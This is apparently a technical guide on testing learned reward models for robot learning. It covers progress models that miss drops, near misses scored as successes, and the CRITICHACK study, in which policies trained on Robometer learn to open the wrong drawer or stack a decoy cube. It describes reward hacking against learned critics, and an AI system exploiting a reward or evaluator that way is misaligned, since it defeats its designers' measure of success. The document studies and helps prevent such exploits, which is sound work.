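Playing a successful video backwards is a poor substitute for recording a real loss of progress, because the gripper moves backwards too. When a real block falls off the table, the gripper carries on, so a model can learn to recognise reversed video without learning to recognise a dropped block. In tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, the reward model RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. A small version of Robo-Dopamine gave a negative score when a shelf fell in one example, but it detected fewer than half of the falls overall.

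Rank correlation with time, the usual summary number, hides this weakness. Suppose a robot drops something after the second of five frames, so that its true progress is 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A model that predicts this progress perfectly has a correlation of 0.9, while one that only tracks elapsed time has a correlation of 1.0.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, therefore compare scores with labels that can fall. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles, about 15.7 hours in all. In 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a drop, and then recovers. Within each stage of the task, the label rises steadily at a rate α per frame. During an error of L frames that starts at progress v, it falls at the rate

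$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

and afterwards climbs in a straight line to the end of the stage. With α = 0.01, v = 0.4 and L = 20, the rate is 0.01 and the label falls to 0.2. If the stage ends 30 frames later at 0.5, the label then rises by 0.01 per frame. The rate of descent is a convention, so a slight slip and a dropped bottle of equal duration cost the same.

Wang and colleagues also trained a progress model, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If two stages look alike, the probabilities can form two peaks, and an average of the two may correspond to neither stage. REMORA instead picks the plausible peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain errors, this method had a mean error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of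 the same probabilities.

SARM, an earlier model trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the moments slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. But its curve was almost three times as rough, which matters if the reward is the change in progress from one step to the next. The benchmark covers one robot and two tasks, and every recording ends in success, so it can't test whether a model detects an attempt that ends in failure. Wang and colleagues have not trained a learner on the scores.

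If the plot shows a failed attempt collecting reward, a confidence gate may help. In RARM, let $r_{j^*}$ be the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's current clip $c_t$. With g for the match score and π for progress along the demonstration, the estimate is

$$p_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{j^*}, & g(c_t,r_{j^*})\ge\delta_{j^*}\ \text{and}\ \pi_{j^*}>p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1}, & \text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$

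The program sets each clip's threshold δ in advance by comparing the demonstration with itself. If the best-matching clip is at 60% progress and has a threshold of 0.8, a match score of 0.75 leaves the progress estimate unchanged and earns no reward. According to Yang and colleagues, who developed RARM, failures tend to appear as a loss of any confident match rather than as a reliable match with an earlier stage.

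Before training, a designer can compare the total reward a model gives a failed attempt with the total it gives a successful one. In one such test, on a single pair of cloth-folding videos, an attempt earned one point whenever the model's estimate reached a new maximum. The failure earned 0.50 times as much as the success with RARM, and between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much with four other models, including Robometer and VIP. Without its gate, RARM gave the failure about 1.89 times as much. A ratio near or above 1 is a reason not to start training. An overly strict gate also hurts learning, because it withholds reward for real progress.

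### Score near misses on their own

A near miss looks like a success in most of the picture, for example when two blocks are in the zone and the third lies on its edge. Near misses need a separate score because they are the failures a learner reaches most easily once it has partly learned the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues measured this problem on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a can and puts it in the right place. From three successful demonstrations, they made clips that ran from the beginning to each possible end point. The model correctly classified all the clips that ended in success, but it also classified 26.1% of the unfinished ones as successful.

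If the same rates held for whole attempts and the learner succeeded 5 times in 100, it would receive 5 rewards for successes and about 25 for unfinished attempts, so about five in six rewards would be wrong.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. A second model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

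$$O=\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects and TPR is the share of successful clips that it accepts. After 100 proposals, the false positives had fallen from 26.1% to 0%, and the true positives from 100% to 68.8%. The better instructions describe what a camera can verify, such as a mug standing fully under the coffee machine. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that is how it looks to the model next to the gripper.

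Because true positives carry little weight, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.000, well above the original instruction's 0.749 and just below the final one's 1.007. A search that finds such an instruction usually gets stuck there, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches and kept the best result.

The learner can evidently improve even when some of its successes go unrewarded. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% on simulated tasks. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, it did about as well as a hand-written success test, and after around 100 attempts the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

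The false-positive rate of zero was measured on the same demonstrations used to choose the wording, so it may not hold for new attempts, especially if the lighting or camera changes. The negative examples are also all unfinished versions of correct attempts, so none shows the arm completing the task with the wrong object.

### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examined that failure in simulation. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed at the requested task. They got the position of every drawer from the simulator, information the reward models didn't have.

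After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with a reward at the end of each attempt. For Robometer, the reward was the probability of success it estimated from eight frames. Luo and colleagues tested the resulting policies from 512 fixed starting points. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

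| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs with Robometer increased both outcomes. The small rise with the simulator's measure is within the margin of error. The policy, task and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must account for the difference. Robometer's published recipe also ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule would have stopped 89% of the wrong-drawer attempts and 73% of the successes.

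The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, which ran the policies without further training. Wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% of 120 trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure, so a designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

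**Overall accuracy can hide wrong-drawer errors.** AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the untrained policy's attempts was 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-drawer attempts alone.

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer attempts and 352 were other failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress. The AUROC against these other failures was 0.914, so

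$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

Even if every wrong-drawer attempt had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

**The success rate doesn't reveal it either.** In an idealised account of training, the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table applies this formula to the policy's actual starting shares, with illustrative rewards of 0.7 for both successes and wrong-drawer attempts and 0.2 for other failures.

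| Outcome | Before training | Reward | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.7 | 23.6% | 42.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.7 | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 57.1% | 22.9% |

For β = 1, the multipliers are $e^{0.7}$ ≈ 2.01 and $e^{0.2}$ ≈ 1.22. The average reward before training is 0.36, so both outcomes with a reward of 0.7 become more common and the third becomes less common. The wrong drawer only needs to score higher than the average attempt to become more common, not higher than the right drawer. Robometer's real averages were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall.

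When Luo and colleagues set β to match the reward gained in training, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 points for success and 10.2 for wrong-drawer failures. The formula only reweights attempts that the initial policy already made, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

If the highest-scoring attempts are on the wrong object, stronger training also reduces success. In a simpler version of the experiment, the learner could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined its movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54.

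With the same drawer videos but the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores were close to zero, so Robometer did recognise the type of task. But with an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher than those that opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60, so it did not reliably distinguish the drawers. The Robometer paper shows examples in which attempts at the wrong task score low throughout, but a few such examples don't guarantee the same result for objects that differ only in position.

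### A check that needs only the untrained policy

The same formula gives a test to run before training:

1. Run the untrained policy from the starting points planned for the evaluation.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

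In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average over all of them. That average isn't the right comparison in Luo and colleagues' second task, where a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube mostly by position, so stacking the decoy mainly took the place of stacking the target.

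With the decoy in the position that Robometer scored higher, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The check predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. After the cubes swapped places, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. The check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Comparing decoy stacks with the average over all attempts, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase in this second case.

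The check was right in all nine of the main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the videos. However, someone has to think to include "wrong object" as a category and know which attempts compete. The check also can't score a trick that the untrained policy never shows.

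### Put the other objects back before scoring

To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues removed the credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the simulator puts those objects back in their initial positions, renders the eight frames again and sends them to the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show the drawer closed and the robot pulling at nothing.

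In the drawer task, this reset lowered the average score of wrong-drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original Robometer reward, at almost the same success rate. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

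A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the untrained policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would have given them no reward.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that records the position of every object, so a robot that practises on a real table can't use it directly. Re-rendering also hides all damage to unnamed objects, including damage the designer would care about. Luo and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks and ran only the drawer policies on a robot.

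If labelled attempts are available, a classifier can be trained to recognise success instead. One trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts gave low scores to failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer. When used as the reward, starting from a different policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures. Unlike the re-rendered reward, which needs no labels, this approach needs new ones for every task.

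### Change the camera and the body

The designer should next repeat the scores with the camera turned and shifted, as described for the camera setup, and then hide the part of the scene that shows whether the task succeeded. For the gripper, this means covering the zone in the last frames of a successful sweep and of a failed one. If both still score high, the reward model is basing its score on the movement. None of the 27 models that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested signalled that the necessary view was missing. A low score doesn't reliably indicate a missing view either, because it can also mean that the task has failed.

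The recordings also have to show the learner's own body. A reward that separates good sweeps from bad ones by a human hand may fail to do so for a gripper, whose unfinished sweeps look different. The maze reward still gave reward in hallways despite high goal retrieval accuracy on the learner's own images. The designer should therefore include states that appear in no demonstration, such as the gripper resting in the zone without any blocks, or hovering between the camera and the table.

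Yang and colleagues expect RARM to become less reliable when the body, viewpoint or scene changes a lot. They also expect trouble when a task repeats a stage, because similar images then occur at different levels of progress. The gripper's three trips repeat a stage, so the test should include recordings from both the first and the last trip.

### Train briefly and count successes another way

Only training shows which behaviors the learner will find to raise its reward. The first run should be short and use a measure of success that is not part of the reward. In a simulator, this can be the coordinates of the blocks. On a real table, a person can count the blocks, preferably without seeing the reward scores. The count should have at least three categories, as in the drawer task, because a single success rate can rise while a specific failure also becomes more common.

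If a true success signal is available, a control policy trained on it for the same number of attempts shows whether a bad result comes from the reward or from the learning algorithm.

Watching the highest-scoring videos is the easiest way to find an exploit. Luo and colleagues also trained policies starting from one that had already been trained on learned rewards. Across all the attempts in that study, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer, compared with about three expected in a random sample of 16. It also helps to sort the videos by how much their scores exceed those expected from the independent measure.

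Small changes in the counts are harder to interpret. In the same study, wrong-drawer failures rose by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40, and measuring this took 512 tests per policy. An early trial on the real arm used 40 attempts per policy and found an increase from 22.5% to 37.5%, which could have been due to chance. With only 40 trials, a clear trick on video is stronger evidence than a difference of a few successes.

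Testing should also include disturbances, because a policy can score well by repeating one path. Yang and colleagues displaced a simulated arm mid-attempt. Success with RARM fell from 95.6% without a disturbance to 78.9% after a 10 cm displacement and 48.2% after 20 cm. With Robometer, it fell from 48.8% to 34.7% and 23.7%.

If the run reveals an exploit, the designer has to change the reward. Training more gently only delays the problem, since wrong-drawer failures grew at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting behaviour. The designer can label the new failures, add them to the reward model's training data and repeat the earlier tests. OpenAI did this continuously by having people compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changed, choosing clips where the reward was least certain. New comparisons don't help if the camera angle still hides the mistake from the judges.

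| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but independent success stays near zero | Unfinished attempts count as successes | Test the instruction on clips cut short and rewrite it, or withhold reward for doubtful matches |
| Success and wrong-object failures rise together | Wrong-object failures score above the attempts they replace | Re-render with unnamed objects back in place, or train a success classifier on labelled failures |
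| Reward keeps rising while success falls | The highest scores belong to failures | Stop, watch the top-scoring videos and change the reward |
| The score climbs during a stall or after a drop | The model follows elapsed time | Use a model trained on real errors and recoveries |
| A failed attempt earns as much as a successful one | Weak matches with the demonstration count as progress | Add a confidence threshold and check that successes still earn reward |
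| The score jumps between two levels | Two stages look alike | Give the model a memory of earlier frames |
| The object is hidden but the score stays high | The camera can't see the decisive detail | Add a second camera or depth cues |
| The learner waits beside the goal | The reward pays for closeness at every step | Pay for changes in progress, with a separate success reward |
| Good attempts hardly ever earn reward | The instruction or threshold is too strict | Relax it until most known successes pass, then recheck the near misses |
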